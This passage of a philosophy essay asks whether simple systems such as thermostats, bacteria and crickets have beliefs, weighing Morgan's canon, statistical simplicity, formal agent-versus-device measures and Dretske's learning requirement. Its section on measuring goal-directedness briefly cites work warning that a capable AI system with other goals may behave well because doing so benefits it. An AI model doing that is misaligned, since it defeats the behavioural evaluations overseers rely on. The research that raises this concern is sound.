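Some philosophers think the usefulness of these explanations tells us even less. *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* argues that talk of representation helps neuroscientists build and understand causal models of the brain, and that we can see how it helps without deciding whether there is such a property as representation. For example, the activity of place cells correlates with both where the rat is and where it is about to turn, and calling the cells representations of place directs attention to the first correlation. Frances Egan goes further and treats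 content as a gloss that scientists add to a theory, rather than as part of the theory. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, object that neuroscientists must assign content to brain structures before they can decide which ones to treat as representations, so content must be part of the theory.

Success semantics cannot easily accept Egan's view that content is only a helpful gloss, because it is a theory of what content is. On Egan's view, we could attribute content to the rat but not the thermostat whenever that suited us. That would remove the liberality objection, but it would also leave the theory with no facts about content to explain.

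### A test for proposed cut-offs

The explanatory demands separate the rat from the thermostat fairly well, but they do not say exactly where to draw the line. Philosophers who want a definite cut-off usually look for a property that real representations have and detectors lack. According to Artiga, such a property has to meet three conditions:

- Clear cases of representation have it.
- Detectors lack it.
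- It is relevant to whether something is a representation.

A proposed cut-off can easily meet two of these conditions and fail the third. Requiring that the subject be able to express the content fails the first, because an infant's memory of where a toy is represents something even though the infant cannot put it into words. Requiring that the state be capable of being false fails the second, because detectors can be false too, as when ants carry live pupae to the refuse pile. Requiring a large brain would exclude crickets and flytraps, but nobody has explained why brain size should matter to whether a system's states are about anything.

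Artiga thinks William Ramsey's demand has difficulty meeting the second condition. Everyone agrees that a representation has to do a representing job, but they disagree about whether detectors do one. Many other proposals have difficulty meeting the third condition. It is often clear that beliefs have some property that detectors lack, but much less clear that a state needs this property to have content.

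If we replace "representation" with "belief" in the test, the result can change. Artiga denies that a state must be able to produce more than one response to count as a representation, because he sees no reason why a state that always leads to the same behaviour could not be about something. The requirement is much more plausible for belief, since a belief that could only ever lead to one action would be very strange. A philosopher could therefore agree with Artiga that the cricket's nerve cell represents a bat, but deny that the cricket believes there is a bat nearby because the cell's activity is tied to a single response.

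## Should the explanation that assumes the simplest mind be preferred?

If we could explain a cricket's escape from a bat either by a belief or by a nerve cell tied to a single response, many people would choose the nerve cell because that explanation assumes a simpler mind. Morgan's canon, a rule in animal psychology, recommends this choice. It differs from Burge's charge that content adds nothing to an explanation, because the canon applies even when both explanations work. If the canon is sound, it seems to immediately rule out crediting thermostats and bacteria with beliefs.

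### What Morgan meant

In *An Introduction to Comparative Psychology* (1894), Conwy Lloyd Morgan wrote, roughly, that we may not interpret an action as the outcome of "a higher psychical faculty" if we can interpret it as the outcome of "one which stands lower in the psychological scale". A dog that opens a latched gate with its nose might understand how latches work, or it might have hit on the movement by accident and repeated it because it led outside. Fitzpatrick notes in *Against Morgan's Canon* that Morgan's contemporaries tended to assume such a dog was reasoning.

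Morgan's argument for the canon comes from evolution. An animal's mind might match ours in the lower faculties and lack the higher ones, or it might have all our faculties in the same proportions but weaker. Morgan thought it most likely that each faculty varies separately, because each species develops whatever helps it in its own conditions of life. He also thought that higher faculties evolve out of lower ones, so an animal may be at a stage before a higher faculty has appeared. We should therefore not assume that it has one without good reason.

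As it stands, this shows only that the faculty may be missing. Sober (2000), in *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*, said that the argument does not work. But Clatterbuck and Sober (2025), in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*, defend it as a good argument within Morgan's own framework, which also assumes that an animal with a higher faculty must have the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. If a lower faculty accounts for everything a species does, then a higher one would apparently have brought no advantage, and we should not expect it to have evolved. A single action tells us much less, because a dog might open gates by habit and still need to reason about something else.

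Morgan dealt with this in the second edition, in 1903, by adding that we may explain an action by higher processes if we have independent evidence that the animal has them. The woman's trip to the cupboard could be mere habit, but she can also tell us where the cookies are and hide them from her children. We can therefore follow the canon without treating the trip as a habit.

Morgan preferred not to commit himself about creatures very unlike us. He imagined a thinking chronometer that takes other timepieces apart to find out whether they have minds like its own. It declines to give an opinion about a kitchen clock, which runs on weights and a pendulum. The kitchen clock stands for insects, worms and amoebas. Declining to give an opinion about an amoeba is not the same as saying that it has no beliefs.

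### Denying a belief or declining to assert one

Fitzpatrick distinguishes two versions of the canon that Morgan conflated. When a higher and a lower explanation both fit the evidence, the stronger version requires that we accept the lower one, while the weaker version requires only that we not accept the higher one.

The liberality objection needs the stronger version, because one of its premises is that thermostats, bacteria and flytraps do not have beliefs. The weaker version supports only the claim that nobody has yet shown that they do. The stronger version is much harder to justify, because it has us accept an explanation that the evidence does not favour. Sober points out that we can err by crediting an animal with a faculty it lacks or by denying it one that it has. The canon makes the first error rarer, but that does not justify it, just as making the second error rarer would not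 justify a rule in favour of generous attributions.

Defenders of the canon reply that we are far more prone to the first error. Fitzpatrick and Goodrich, in *Building a science of animal minds*, describe a report that Morgan criticised in 1886. An orangutan had untied three knots in a rope that was too short to help it reach a key, and the witness wrote that it had recognised the obstacle to its desires. Morgan pointed out that the witness had seen the untying and inferred the rest. Such mistakes are also damaging because they are hard to correct. As Dennett's lectern shows, we can usually find some belief and desire to fit whatever a thing has done, so somebody who has settled on one such explanation may see no need to test others. M. R. Karin-D'Arcy argued in 2005 that the canon improves science by forcing researchers to investigate further.

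Fitzpatrick accepts that researchers should dig deeper, but asks why they should do so only when an explanation assumes a more complex mind. For much of the twentieth century, psychologists assumed, with little direct evidence, that conditioning explained all animal behaviour. Randy Gallistel has long argued that the usual models of associative learning cannot explain even standard conditioning experiments. An explanation accepted by default gets little scrutiny, and it can also discourage discoveries. Karl von Frisch needed decades to establish that honeybees tell one another about food by dancing, and throughout that time someone could have said that the bees simply followed the scent of returning foragers.

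Sara Shettleworth and Peter Carruthers defend the canon differently, by arguing that lower processes are more common in nature and so more probable in any given case. This is reasonable for some species, and Fitzpatrick agrees that a fruit fly's brain is probably too small for it to think about its own thoughts. But evidence about fruit flies does not support a general preference that would apply equally to chimpanzees. He proposes instead that we endorse an explanation only if the evidence, of whatever kind, favours it over its rivals, whether higher or lower.

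*Anthropomorphism & Anthropectomy* suggests, as a compromise, that the field does best when researchers with opposite biases compete. Morgan's canon could then be a good working policy for a sceptic, but its usefulness would depend on other researchers following the opposite policy, so it would give us no reason to believe that a bacterium has no beliefs. The worry that we habitually attribute minds too readily also has little force here, since hardly anyone is likely to take a thermostat's beliefs too seriously.

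### Simple in what way?

People often defend the canon as a case of Ockham's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simpler of two explanations. Thomas (2019), in *Morgan's Canon*, found this reading in 18 of 32 history of psychology textbooks. Morgan himself conceded that it often seems simpler to explain an animal's behaviour as the result of reasoning, but denied that simplicity is a test of truth. A sudden crack in the earth would be a simpler explanation of the Grand Canyon than a river cutting through rock for ages, but it is wrong.

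Simplicity would not clearly support the canon anyway, because there are several ways to measure it. Trial and error is simpler than reasoning if we measure how sophisticated the animal's mental processes have to be. But it may be less simple if we count the assumptions in the whole explanation, since we have to assume that the animal had the right experiences beforehand.

Sober discusses a third measure, the number of evolutionary changes an explanation requires. Biologists use it to reconstruct family trees, preferring the tree that requires the fewest changes. Suppose that people and chimpanzees behave in the same way, and that people do so because of a certain mental state. If chimpanzees have the same state, it could have evolved just once, in a common ancestor. If they rely on some other mechanism, at least two changes must have occurred. Frans de Waal uses this argument to defend crediting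 other species with minds like ours, which is the opposite of what the canon recommends.

The argument from counting evolutionary changes works only if both species inherited the behaviour from a common ancestor, so it gives us no reason to think that ants which make "slaves" of other ants have human motives. It also fails if the behaviour has different physical causes in the two species, because then there were two changes whatever we say about their minds. A bacterium's run towards food and a woman's walk to the cupboard are not versions of one inherited behaviour, and a thermostat has no ancestors. The argument therefore gives us no reason to credit bacteria or thermostats with beliefs.

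### Forty rules or one belief

The number of assumptions is more useful for comparing rats with thermostats. Suppose the food in a maze may be in any of four corners, and we release a rat from any of ten places. If the rat goes to the corner where it last found food, we could explain this by a list of rules, such as "when released at the third place after finding food in the north-east corner, turn left and then right". We would need 40 such rules, and an eleventh starting place would add four more. We would also have to assume that the rat has learned each route separately. If it succeeds on its first run from a new place, we can only add a rule after the fact.

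Alternatively, we could suppose that the rat wants food, believes that the food is where it last found it, and knows its way around the maze. This hypothesis covers the eleventh starting place without any additions. If the rat sometimes looks for water as well, the list of rules may double, but we need to add only one desire and one belief to the hypothesis.

Comparing three assumptions with 40 makes the belief hypothesis look simpler than it is, because knowing one's way around a maze is a large ability to count as a single assumption. How to count assumptions exactly is a further question. But the complexity of that assumption stays about the same as situations are added, while the list of rules keeps growing. A single rule is simpler when there is one corner and one starting place, but at some point, with enough situations, the belief hypothesis becomes simpler.

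A critic could shorten the list to one rule, "go to where the food last was". The rat can follow this rule only if something inside it keeps track of where the food was, so the short rule also requires a representation. That representation need not be a belief, but the case for calling it one is stronger if the same state also serves the rat's other desires.

The belief hypothesis adds nothing to the explanation of what a thermostat does, because one rule about when its switch opens and closes already covers all of it. The hypothesis would have to restate part of that rule, to say when the thermostat comes to believe that the room is too cold, and then add a desire. The same is true of a thermostat with a dial, since the rule "close the switch half a degree below the setting" covers every setting.

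Much the same is true of *E. coli*. The rule that it tumbles less when conditions are improving applies to any patch of food it meets, so the list does not grow as the bacterium moves around.

### Over-fitting and false beliefs

Statisticians have a more exact way to weigh simplicity against fit, and Sober's chapter *Parsimony and models of animal minds* (2009) connects their methods with the debate over Morgan's canon. Given 15 measurements of July rainfall and the height of corn in August, a curve with 15 adjustable numbers can pass through every point. But it will probably predict new measurements badly because it has fitted chance variation in the sample, a problem known as over-fitting. A straight line that allows for error has only three adjustable numbers and misses many of the points, but it usually predicts better.

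The Akaike information criterion, named after the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, estimates how well a hypothesis will predict new data:

AIC = ln(probability of the data on the best-fitting version of the hypothesis) − number of adjustable parameters

In this form, a higher score is better. The curve fits perfectly, so it scores ln(1) − 15 = −15. If the line gives the data a probability of 2/3, it scores ln(2/3) − 3, or about −3.4.

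Roche and Sober, in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, apply the criterion to the frog that shoots out its tongue at small dark things. If its visual state means "fly", the state is false whenever an airgun pellet sets it off. If it means "fly or pellet", it is true in those cases. They assume for the sake of argument that a state is about whatever makes it more likely to occur when other causes stay the same. Each hypothesis then has one adjustable parameter, so the criterion favors the one that fits the frog's record better. If flies set off the state much more often than pellets do, that can be "fly", even though this hypothesis implies that the frog has more false beliefs.

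Natural selection can favour a frog that tries to tell flies from pellets, even if it is often wrong. Suppose that pellets are five times as common as flies, and that swallowing a pellet does 40 times as much harm as eating a fly does good. A frog that only ever believes "fly or pellet" is never wrong when it strikes, but it swallows every pellet. A frog that tries to tell them apart and gets it wrong half the time misses half the flies but also avoids half the pellets, so it does better overall.

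The criterion can also favour a belief about the outside world over one about the frog's own eye. Suppose ten patterns on the retina can each set off the state with a different probability. A hypothesis about these patterns needs ten parameters, whereas a hypothesis about flies needs only one. Even if the retinal hypothesis gives the data a probability of 9/10 and the fly hypothesis a probability of 1/10, the fly hypothesis scores higher, at about −3.3 compared with −10.1. But if all ten patterns have the same effect, the retinal hypothesis also needs only one parameter, and it scores higher than the fly hypothesis, at about −1.1.

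A thermostat is more like this last case. The temperature at the sensor predicts the closed switch better than the room temperature does, and an explanation that uses it needs no more parameters. By this method, the switch would be about the air at the sensor, not the room.

None of this shows whether the frog or the thermostat has beliefs. Roche and Sober explicitly assume that the organisms they discuss have beliefs, and ask only which ones. The criterion also measures expected predictive accuracy, which differs from truth because a simple but false hypothesis can predict better than a complicated but true one.

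### Is belief a higher faculty?

Morgan's canon counts against crediting a bacterium with beliefs only if having a belief is higher on the psychological scale than whatever the bacterium does. Some critics doubt that such a scale exists. Fitzpatrick thinks we can rank processes by how sophisticated they are, with reflexes below planning and planning below thinking about one's own thoughts. That ordering is plausible, but where belief belongs in it is not obvious. The woman's belief that there are cookies in the cupboard seems to belong well above a reflex, because she can draw conclusions from it and use it in many plans.

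On the wide reading of success semantics, however, a belief requires none of this, and a state in the bacterium's chemistry counts as one. The chemical explanation and the explanation by belief then do not compete, like Artiga's two explanations of the heated balloon, so the chemical one is not an alternative that assumes a simpler mind.

The objector may well be right that a belief needs more than a success condition. But saying so already rejects the wide reading, and the canon gives no reason to reject it. We can apply the canon only after deciding which states are higher, and the two sides disagree about whether a belief is higher than a low level of phosphorylated CheY. Using the canon against success semantics therefore repeats the liberality objection without supporting it.

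The objector has a stronger argument in the comparison between the rat and the thermostat, which shows a difference in what the two systems can do. We can recognise that difference without a general preference for explanations that assume simpler minds. The objector still has to show that belief requires some ability that the rat has and the thermostat lacks.

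## Can one calculate whether a system is better described as having beliefs?

Comparing 40 rules with one belief did not settle how to count assumptions. The standard method in computer science is to write each description as a program and measure its length. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) use this idea to calculate the probability that a system is an agent with a goal rather than a device that follows a rule. Two other proposals are to check whether a system's inner states change as beliefs should, and to work out which goals and beliefs would make its behaviour the best possible.

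### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues describe a device by the output it gives for each history of inputs, and an agent by the goal it pursues. To predict an agent, we work out which actions would best achieve its goal and allow for some mistakes. The two hypotheses start out equally probable. Bayes' rule then raises the probability of whichever one better predicted what the system did:

P(agent, given the behaviour) = A / (A + D)

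Here A is the probability that the system would have behaved as it did if it were an agent, and D is the same probability if it were a device. A averages over many possible goals, and D over many possible rules. In the general version, a rule whose program is ℓ bits long has a weight of 2^−ℓ, so every extra bit halves its weight. A rule that is a long list of special cases may therefore fit the record perfectly and still contribute almost nothing to D. Goals can be weighted in the same way, or equally if there are only a few.

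In the experiments, a triangle moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device hypothesis, each move depended only on the triangle's last move and on what was in the square ahead. Under the agent hypothesis, the triangle wanted to reach one of the balloons.

When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the probability that it was an agent fell below one in 200 million. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the probability that it was a device fell to about one in a thousand. Because the blue balloon was hard to reach, the agent hypothesis was still more probable when the triangle took 66 steps to get there instead of the 36 it needed. The device hypothesis was more probable for a triangle that turned whenever it met a wall, although one might say that it wanted to avoid walls. After 100 random moves, the device hypothesis had a probability of 92%, but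 neither hypothesis had predicted the moves well.

In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The device hypothesis did better than the hypothesis of an agent with a single fixed goal, but much worse than the hypothesis of an agent that occasionally changes its goal. The result therefore depends on which kinds of agent we consider.

Beliefs play almost no part in these experiments. The agent hypothesis assumes that the triangle knows the map, so the triangle can make mistakes but never has a false belief. The general definition allows an agent to have false beliefs about its surroundings and correct them, but the experiments did not test this.

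### Why the thermostat is near the border

Orseau and colleagues discuss the thermostat only informally. We can describe it by a rule, "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating", or by a goal, "keep the temperature close to the setting". These are about equally short. Suppose that both descriptions predict everything the thermostat does. The record then favours neither, and only their lengths matter. If the goal takes k more bits to state than the rule, the formula becomes:

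P(agent) = 1 / (1 + 2^k)

If the two hypotheses have descriptions of equal length, the probability of the goal hypothesis is 1/2. If its description is three bits longer, the probability is 1/9, and if it is three bits shorter, 8/9. Watching the thermostat for another ten years would not change these probabilities, since the two hypotheses make the same predictions.

A real thermostat might break the tie. The goal of staying close to 20 °C does not explain why the heating comes on only at 19.5 °C, whereas a rule that includes both switching points does. We could add to the goal that switching should be as rare as possible, but that makes the goal longer.

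The policy network of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, can play at a high level by choosing moves directly from the board position, without searching ahead, so it is as reactive as a thermostat. But describing its rule in full takes an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas its goal is simply to win at Go. The agent hypothesis therefore has a large advantage, even though the goal does not predict the network's particular mistakes.

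The size of the advantage depends on how we measure simplicity. A general program for working out the best way to reach any goal is itself a device. We can therefore describe any agent as a device by combining this program with the agent's goal. This lengthens the description by at most the length of the program, however complicated the agent's behaviour is. If we measure simplicity only by length, this limits the advantage of the agent hypothesis.

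Orseau and colleagues consider penalising devices for computing time as well, which counts heavily against such a program. But the agent hypothesis is not penalised for its planning, so almost everything may look like an agent. They suggest compensating by counting the length of the goal twice. If the thermostat's rule and goal each take 20 bits, and we ignore the small penalty for computing time, this change lowers the probability that it is an agent from 1/2 to about one in a million, even though the thermostat itself is the same.

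### Do the inner states change as beliefs should?

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, examine the system's internal workings instead. A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent cannot fully observe its surroundings. They extend a proposal from *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021), which treats a belief as a set of probabilities, such as a 90% chance that the room is cold.

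To interpret a machine, we assign a belief to each of its inner states. We also assign it a model of how the hidden facts change, how its own actions affect them, and what inputs they produce. Suppose that the machine is in a state that we read as belief b. It performs action a, receives input i and moves to a new state. The interpretation is consistent only if the new state expresses the belief that Bayes' rule requires:

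new probability of h = P(h and i, given b and a) / P(i, given b and a)

Here h is a possible hidden fact, such as that the room is cold, and the probabilities on the right come from the assigned model. The machine counts as an agent only if we can also assign it a goal for which its actions are best, given its beliefs.

Consider a thermostat whose switch is closed after every cold reading and open after every warm one. Suppose its assigned model says that the room is equally likely to be cold or warm at each reading, whatever it was before, and that the sensor is right 90% of the time. After a cold reading, the probability that the room is cold should be:

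(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

We can therefore read the closed switch as 90% confidence that the room is cold, and the open switch as 90% confidence that it is warm. These beliefs update correctly whichever state the thermostat starts in. If the goal is to heat the room when it is cold and not when it is warm, the thermostat also acts as well as its beliefs allow, so it counts as an agent.

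Suppose, more realistically, that the room has an 80% chance of staying as it was between readings. If the thermostat is 90% confident that the room is cold, it should assign a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 to the room being cold at the next reading. A second cold reading should then raise its confidence to about 96%. But the switch is still closed, which we have interpreted as 90% confidence. This interpretation is inconsistent because the same state would have to represent two degrees of confidence.

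Biehl and Virgo give an example of a machine whose state is a number between 0 and 1, which they read as the probability the machine assigns to the first of two hidden facts. When the number is 0.5, their model gives a probability of 0.45 that the first fact will hold at the next step. One of the machine's two inputs has a probability of 0.9 if the first fact holds and 0.4 if the second does. If that input arrives, Bayes' rule gives (0.45 × 0.9) / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.648, which is exactly the machine's next state.

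The consistency condition also permits some strange interpretations. We could treat the closed switch as certainty that every future reading will be cold, and the open switch as certainty that every future reading will be warm. When a warm reading arrives while the switch is closed, the thermostat has observed something to which it gave probability zero. Bayes' rule does not define an update in that case, so the thermostat may become certain of the opposite without being inconsistent.

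The condition also does not make temperature the subject of the beliefs. The calculations stay the same if we replace "cold" and "warm" with "wet" and "dry" throughout. Dennett made a similar point when he said that a simple thermostat believes only that some A is too F. Virgo and colleagues leave open whether a designer's intentions or natural selection could favour one interpretation. Appealing to either would bring back a source of goals that teleosemantics relies on.

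In another way, the condition is much too strict. Virgo and colleagues prove that if every input could move a finite machine from any state to any other, all its states must express the same belief. A thermostat whose switch has a one-in-a-million chance of ending up in the wrong position after any reading therefore has no meaningful beliefs. The same is presumably true of people if their brains are at all noisy. This seems to result from requiring perfect updating, and Virgo and colleagues expect that similar conditions exist for approximate updating.

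### Which goals would make the behaviour optimal?

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) consider only how a system would respond to every possible series of inputs, and ignore its inner states. They look for combinations of a goal and an environment in which no other behaviour would do better than the system's. The environment is the one the system "believes" it is in, which may be nothing like its real surroundings. The goal is always for some success to happen at least once, and the system may never find out whether it has.

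Every system fits some combination of beliefs and goals, because if success is impossible whatever the system does, no behaviour is better than any other. To exclude such trivial cases, we could require the behaviour to be better than every alternative. The technical companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), proves that every deterministic behaviour also meets this requirement for some combination.

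The proof constructs a suitable environment for any such behaviour. For a thermostat, it would be a world that gives a 3/4 chance of success at each step until the thermostat breaks its usual rule, after which success is impossible. Following the rule forever makes success certain in the long run, whereas a thermostat that first broke the rule at the tenth step would fail about once in a million times. So the thermostat behaves perfectly for something that believes it must act exactly as it does or lose any further chance of success. Likewise, a lectern behaves perfectly for something that believes it must stay where it is.

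Random behaviour never meets the requirement if we compare it with all possible behaviours, because it is a mixture of deterministic behaviours, and one of those must do at least as well as the mixture. A bacterium that tumbles at random moments therefore fails, even though a lectern passes.

This can change if we compare a system only with others that have equally little memory. Suppose a driver has to take the second exit from a motorway but cannot remember whether they have passed the first. If they always turn off or always drive on, they never succeed. If they turn off at each exit with probability 1/2, they succeed a quarter of the time, which is the best a driver without memory can do.

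McGregor and colleagues doubt that the method Orseau and colleagues propose can, in principle, distinguish agents from non-agents. Their theorem shows that being optimal for some goal is not enough for agency, but Orseau and colleagues also require the goal to be simple. The goal and environment constructed for the thermostat contain its whole rule, so describing them takes at least about as many bits as stating the rule, and the agent hypothesis is no simpler. McGregor and colleagues themselves say that such contrived beliefs will rarely explain anything, and that they do not yet have a measure of which interpretations are better. The remaining doubt is whether a measure of simplicity can be independent of the observer.

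They also find that the beliefs we attribute depend on the goal. Suppose a system needs to succeed only once. Its first step has a 90% chance of succeeding and leading to room X. Otherwise it fails and ends up in room Y, which looks the same. To succeed at the next step, it must take one action in X and a different one in Y. It should choose the action that works in Y, because if it is in X it has already succeeded. We could say that it believes it is in Y, although X is nine times more likely, or that it doesn't care what happens in X. Its behaviour fits both descriptions. This is much like Papineau's problem of one equation with two unknowns.

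### Measures of goal-directedness

Recent work on measuring goals mostly concerns AI systems, because researchers want to detect goals that nobody intended. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard 2025) discusses a definition by MacDermott and colleagues. On this definition, a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that we can predict its choices by assuming that it pursues that goal. A thermostat would presumably score very high for the goal of keeping a room at 20 °C. Unlike the comparison of agents and devices, this measure does not take into account whether a simple rule would predict the choices just as well.

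Rajcic and Søgaard object that the measure cannot show whether a mouse wants cheese if there is no cheese in its maze, because every route is then equally good. MacDermott and colleagues assign a score of zero in such cases, whatever the mouse does, even if it makes a determined search. It is also unclear whether a mouse that finds cheese wanted that piece, any cheese or an end to its hunger. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective measure and shows only how well a formal model fits a system. This seems too strong, because how well a particular model fits can be objective even if the choice of model is not.

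*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares what a system achieves with what it could achieve if it fully used its abilities. A score of 1 means that it does as well as it can, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. A system that is bad at measuring blocks may fail to build the tallest tower and still score 1. A thermostat may also score 1, because it always does as well as it can. The score is useful for measuring how fully a language model uses its abilities toward a goal, but it does not show whether a system has beliefs.

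Other approaches do not rely on behaviour alone. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good goals as systems become more capable, since a system with other goals may benefit from behaving well. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scale by Chiappetta and Mahari whose lowest level of purpose is for purely reactive systems that do not represent a goal. A thermostat presumably belongs there, and AlphaGo's policy network might too, although Orseau and colleagues place the network far from the thermostat. The scale depends on whether a system represents its goal, whereas their method depends only on whether mentioning a goal shortens the description of what the system does.

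### A fact about the system or about the observer?

The three proposals require different information. Orseau and colleagues can work from a limited record of behaviour, but they also need a list of possible goals and an account of the environment. McGregor and colleagues need to know how the system would respond to any possible input. Biehl and Virgo need to know the rules by which its inner states change. If two thermostats behaved identically, but one used a metal strip and the other used a chip that kept a running estimate of the temperature, only Biehl and Virgo's method could distinguish them.

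The method also handles McCarthy's thermostat with the cut wires, which was awkward for success semantics. The switch still changes in the same way after each reading, so we can interpret its state as a belief about the room. But this works only because the method ignores what happens in the real room, which success semantics cannot do.

Whether an interpretation is consistent, or a behaviour is optimal for a given goal, is a fact about the system, but the observer chooses among the interpretations that pass these tests. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) say this explicitly in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. They prove that an observer can interpret any system that succeeds at a regulation task as having and updating beliefs about its environment, though the beliefs may be trivial. An observer can therefore interpret a thermostat that keeps a room at the right temperature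 in this way.

Orseau and colleagues call their probability subjective because it depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases, but how much these matter varies from case to case. An observer would have to favour agents by about 28 bits from the start to reverse the result for the triangle that ran in circles. For the thermostat, a bias of one bit either way is enough to decide the result. This gives a fairly clear meaning to calling the thermostat a borderline case, and it could provide the scale that success semantics lacks.

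However, this scale measures how much we gain by attributing a goal. To measure what we gain by attributing a belief, we would have to compare three hypotheses: that the system is an agent that can be wrong about its surroundings, that it is an agent that always knows the facts, and that it is a device. A rat that goes back to the old corner after someone has moved the food would favour the first hypothesis over the second. A thermostat that turns off the heating because a candle has warmed its sensor would not favour the first over the third, because a rule about the temperature at the sensor already predicts what the thermostat does.

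## Must a believer have learned?

The calculations that Orseau and colleagues propose are based on how a system behaves, not on how it came to behave that way. Fred Dretske thought that this history determines whether the system has beliefs. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he argued that an inner state guides behaviour as a belief does only if the individual has learned to act on it. This requirement would exclude thermostats, bacteria and flytraps, but not Ramsey's chicken, which learned from bad meals.

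### Why the garage door opened

Dretske's argument rests on a distinction between triggering and structuring causes. *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich 1989) illustrates it with a friend's garage door that opens by itself on a warm day. The rising temperature bends the metal strip in a thermostat, which closes a circuit and starts the door's motor. The warmth is the "triggering cause", because it explains why the door opens just then. The "structuring cause" is the friend's reason for having a thermostat control the door, which might be to cool the house, to let the dog out in warm weather, or to play a joke. It explains why this state of the thermostat produces this movement and not some other. Dretske's own example, in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004), is a computer. Moving the mouse triggers the movement of the cursor,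 but the hardware and programming explain why the mouse moves the cursor at all.

Dretske defined behaviour as a process in which an inner state causes a movement. If an experimenter lifts a rat's paw, the paw moves, but the rat has not done anything. When a rat presses a lever, we can therefore ask what set off its inner state and why that state causes pressing. Neuroscientists can answer the first question without mentioning what the state means. Dretske hoped meaning would help to answer the second.

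His main example is a rat that gets food for pressing a lever, but only while a light is on. The explanation goes as follows:

1. Before training, some state in the rat's brain already "indicates" that the light is on, which means that the two reliably occur together. This state does not yet make the rat press anything.
2. The rat happens to press the lever while the light is on, and gets food. Pressing in the dark brings nothing.
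3. After enough rewards, the state begins to cause pressing.

If the food had not depended on the light, the state would not have come to control the rat's paw. The fact that the state indicates the light is therefore part of the structuring cause. For Dretske, the state thereby acquires the function of indicating the light, and so represents that the light is on. He counted such a state as a belief, or at least a "proto-belief", and borrowed Frank Ramsey's description of a belief as a map by which we steer.

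The account allows for false beliefs. *Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics* (Richardson 1996) describes a cat, Zoey, who learned as a kitten to run to her dish at the sound of pouring food. If she comes running when somebody pours marbles, her inner state misrepresents the sound, because the state's function is to indicate food.

The thermostat seems to fit the same pattern, since the engineer connected its metal strip to the heating because the strip indicates the temperature. But this connection, like the thermostat's goal, depends on the engineer's own mental states. In the rat, the rewards make the connection without anyone having to know what the rat's state indicates.

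### Can natural selection do the same job?

The cricket that steers away from bats is a harder case, because no engineer designed it. About a quarter of its auditory receptors respond best to high frequencies, including ultrasound, and signals from its receptors reach AN2, the nerve cell behind the escape. Selection presumably favoured this arrangement because AN2 tended to fire when a bat was near, so Artiga argues that what AN2 indicates is a structuring cause of the cricket's behaviour, as Dretske's model requires.

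Dretske denied this. He followed Robert Cummins in holding that natural selection explains how common a trait is in a population, but not why individuals have it. Suppose a basketball team accepts only players taller than 1.9 metres. The rule explains why everyone on the team is tall, but a particular player is tall because of her genes and childhood diet. Similarly, selection explains why nearly all crickets steer away from ultrasound, since bats ate more of those that did not, but a particular cricket steers away because of its genes and how it developed. If selection cannot explain why this cricket has its wiring, it cannot explain the resulting behaviour either.

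Artiga answers that selection does more than remove unsuccessful variants. A complex trait such as an eye arises in many steps, and when selection makes one step common, the next useful mutation can occur in many more animals. Most philosophers now accept that selection helps explain why such traits exist, but Artiga notes that they still disagree about whether it explains why a particular individual has one. Those who think it does can point out that, without earlier rounds of selection, the genes this cricket inherited would probably never have come together. Their opponents can reply that different crickets would then have existed, rather than this cricket with different wiring.

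That remaining dispute is the one that matters to Dretske, because he wants to explain what an individual does. Artiga tries to avoid it by pointing out that, in Dretske's model, a process need only maintain the connection between state and movement, not create it. Selection does this by weeding out crickets that lack the connection. But it maintains the connection only in the population, not inside any one cricket. If every bat died tomorrow, a cricket alive today would keep turning away from ultrasound for the rest of its life, whereas the rat would eventually stop pressing the lever if pressing no longer brought food.

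Dretske had a second argument, about moths that flee from bats. If, through some recent freak of nature, the inner state that used to signal a bat came to signal a willing mate, the moth would still flee. Dretske concluded that its behaviour does not depend on what the state indicates. Artiga, who credits the point to Dennett, replies that this is equally true of learned behaviour. The trained rat will still press the lever on the first trial after the light has come to mean an electric shock. Dretske stipulates that selection has had no time to respond to the change, so for a fair comparison he must give learning no time either.

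This reply to the argument is convincing. But given time, the rat itself changes, whereas only the moth's descendants do. This difference matters little to whether the moth's state represents a bat, and Artiga adds that cognitive scientists do not usually ask whether a representation is innate before using its content in an explanation. The difference matters more to whether the moth believes that a bat is near, because we normally expect a believer to be able to change its own mind.

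Dennett's *Ways of Establishing Harmony* (1991) replies to Dretske. Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) reports the objection as being that it is unclear why learning must establish the connection when evolution or design could do so. One possible answer is that, without the learning requirement, thermostats would be agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin finds this answer unsatisfying, and it would not help against the liberality objection, because it assumes which systems we should exclude. A better answer is that learning gives a system some independence from whatever initially shaped it. A thermostat's engineer had to know that cold rooms need heating, whereas a rat can learn where to find food without anyone having known the location beforehand.

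Dennett also rejects the contrast between things with a designer and things without one. He argues that the content of our own mental states is derived too, because natural selection designed us much as a programmer designs a program. Nanay (2006), in *The biological plausibility of Dennett's position*, objects that Dennett misunderstands how selection works. Dretske could accept either view. His case against crediting the cricket with beliefs is that the connection, as in the thermostat, was there before the individual had any experience of its own, and this holds whether or not selection is a kind of designer.

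### Two chickens and a thermostat that wires itself

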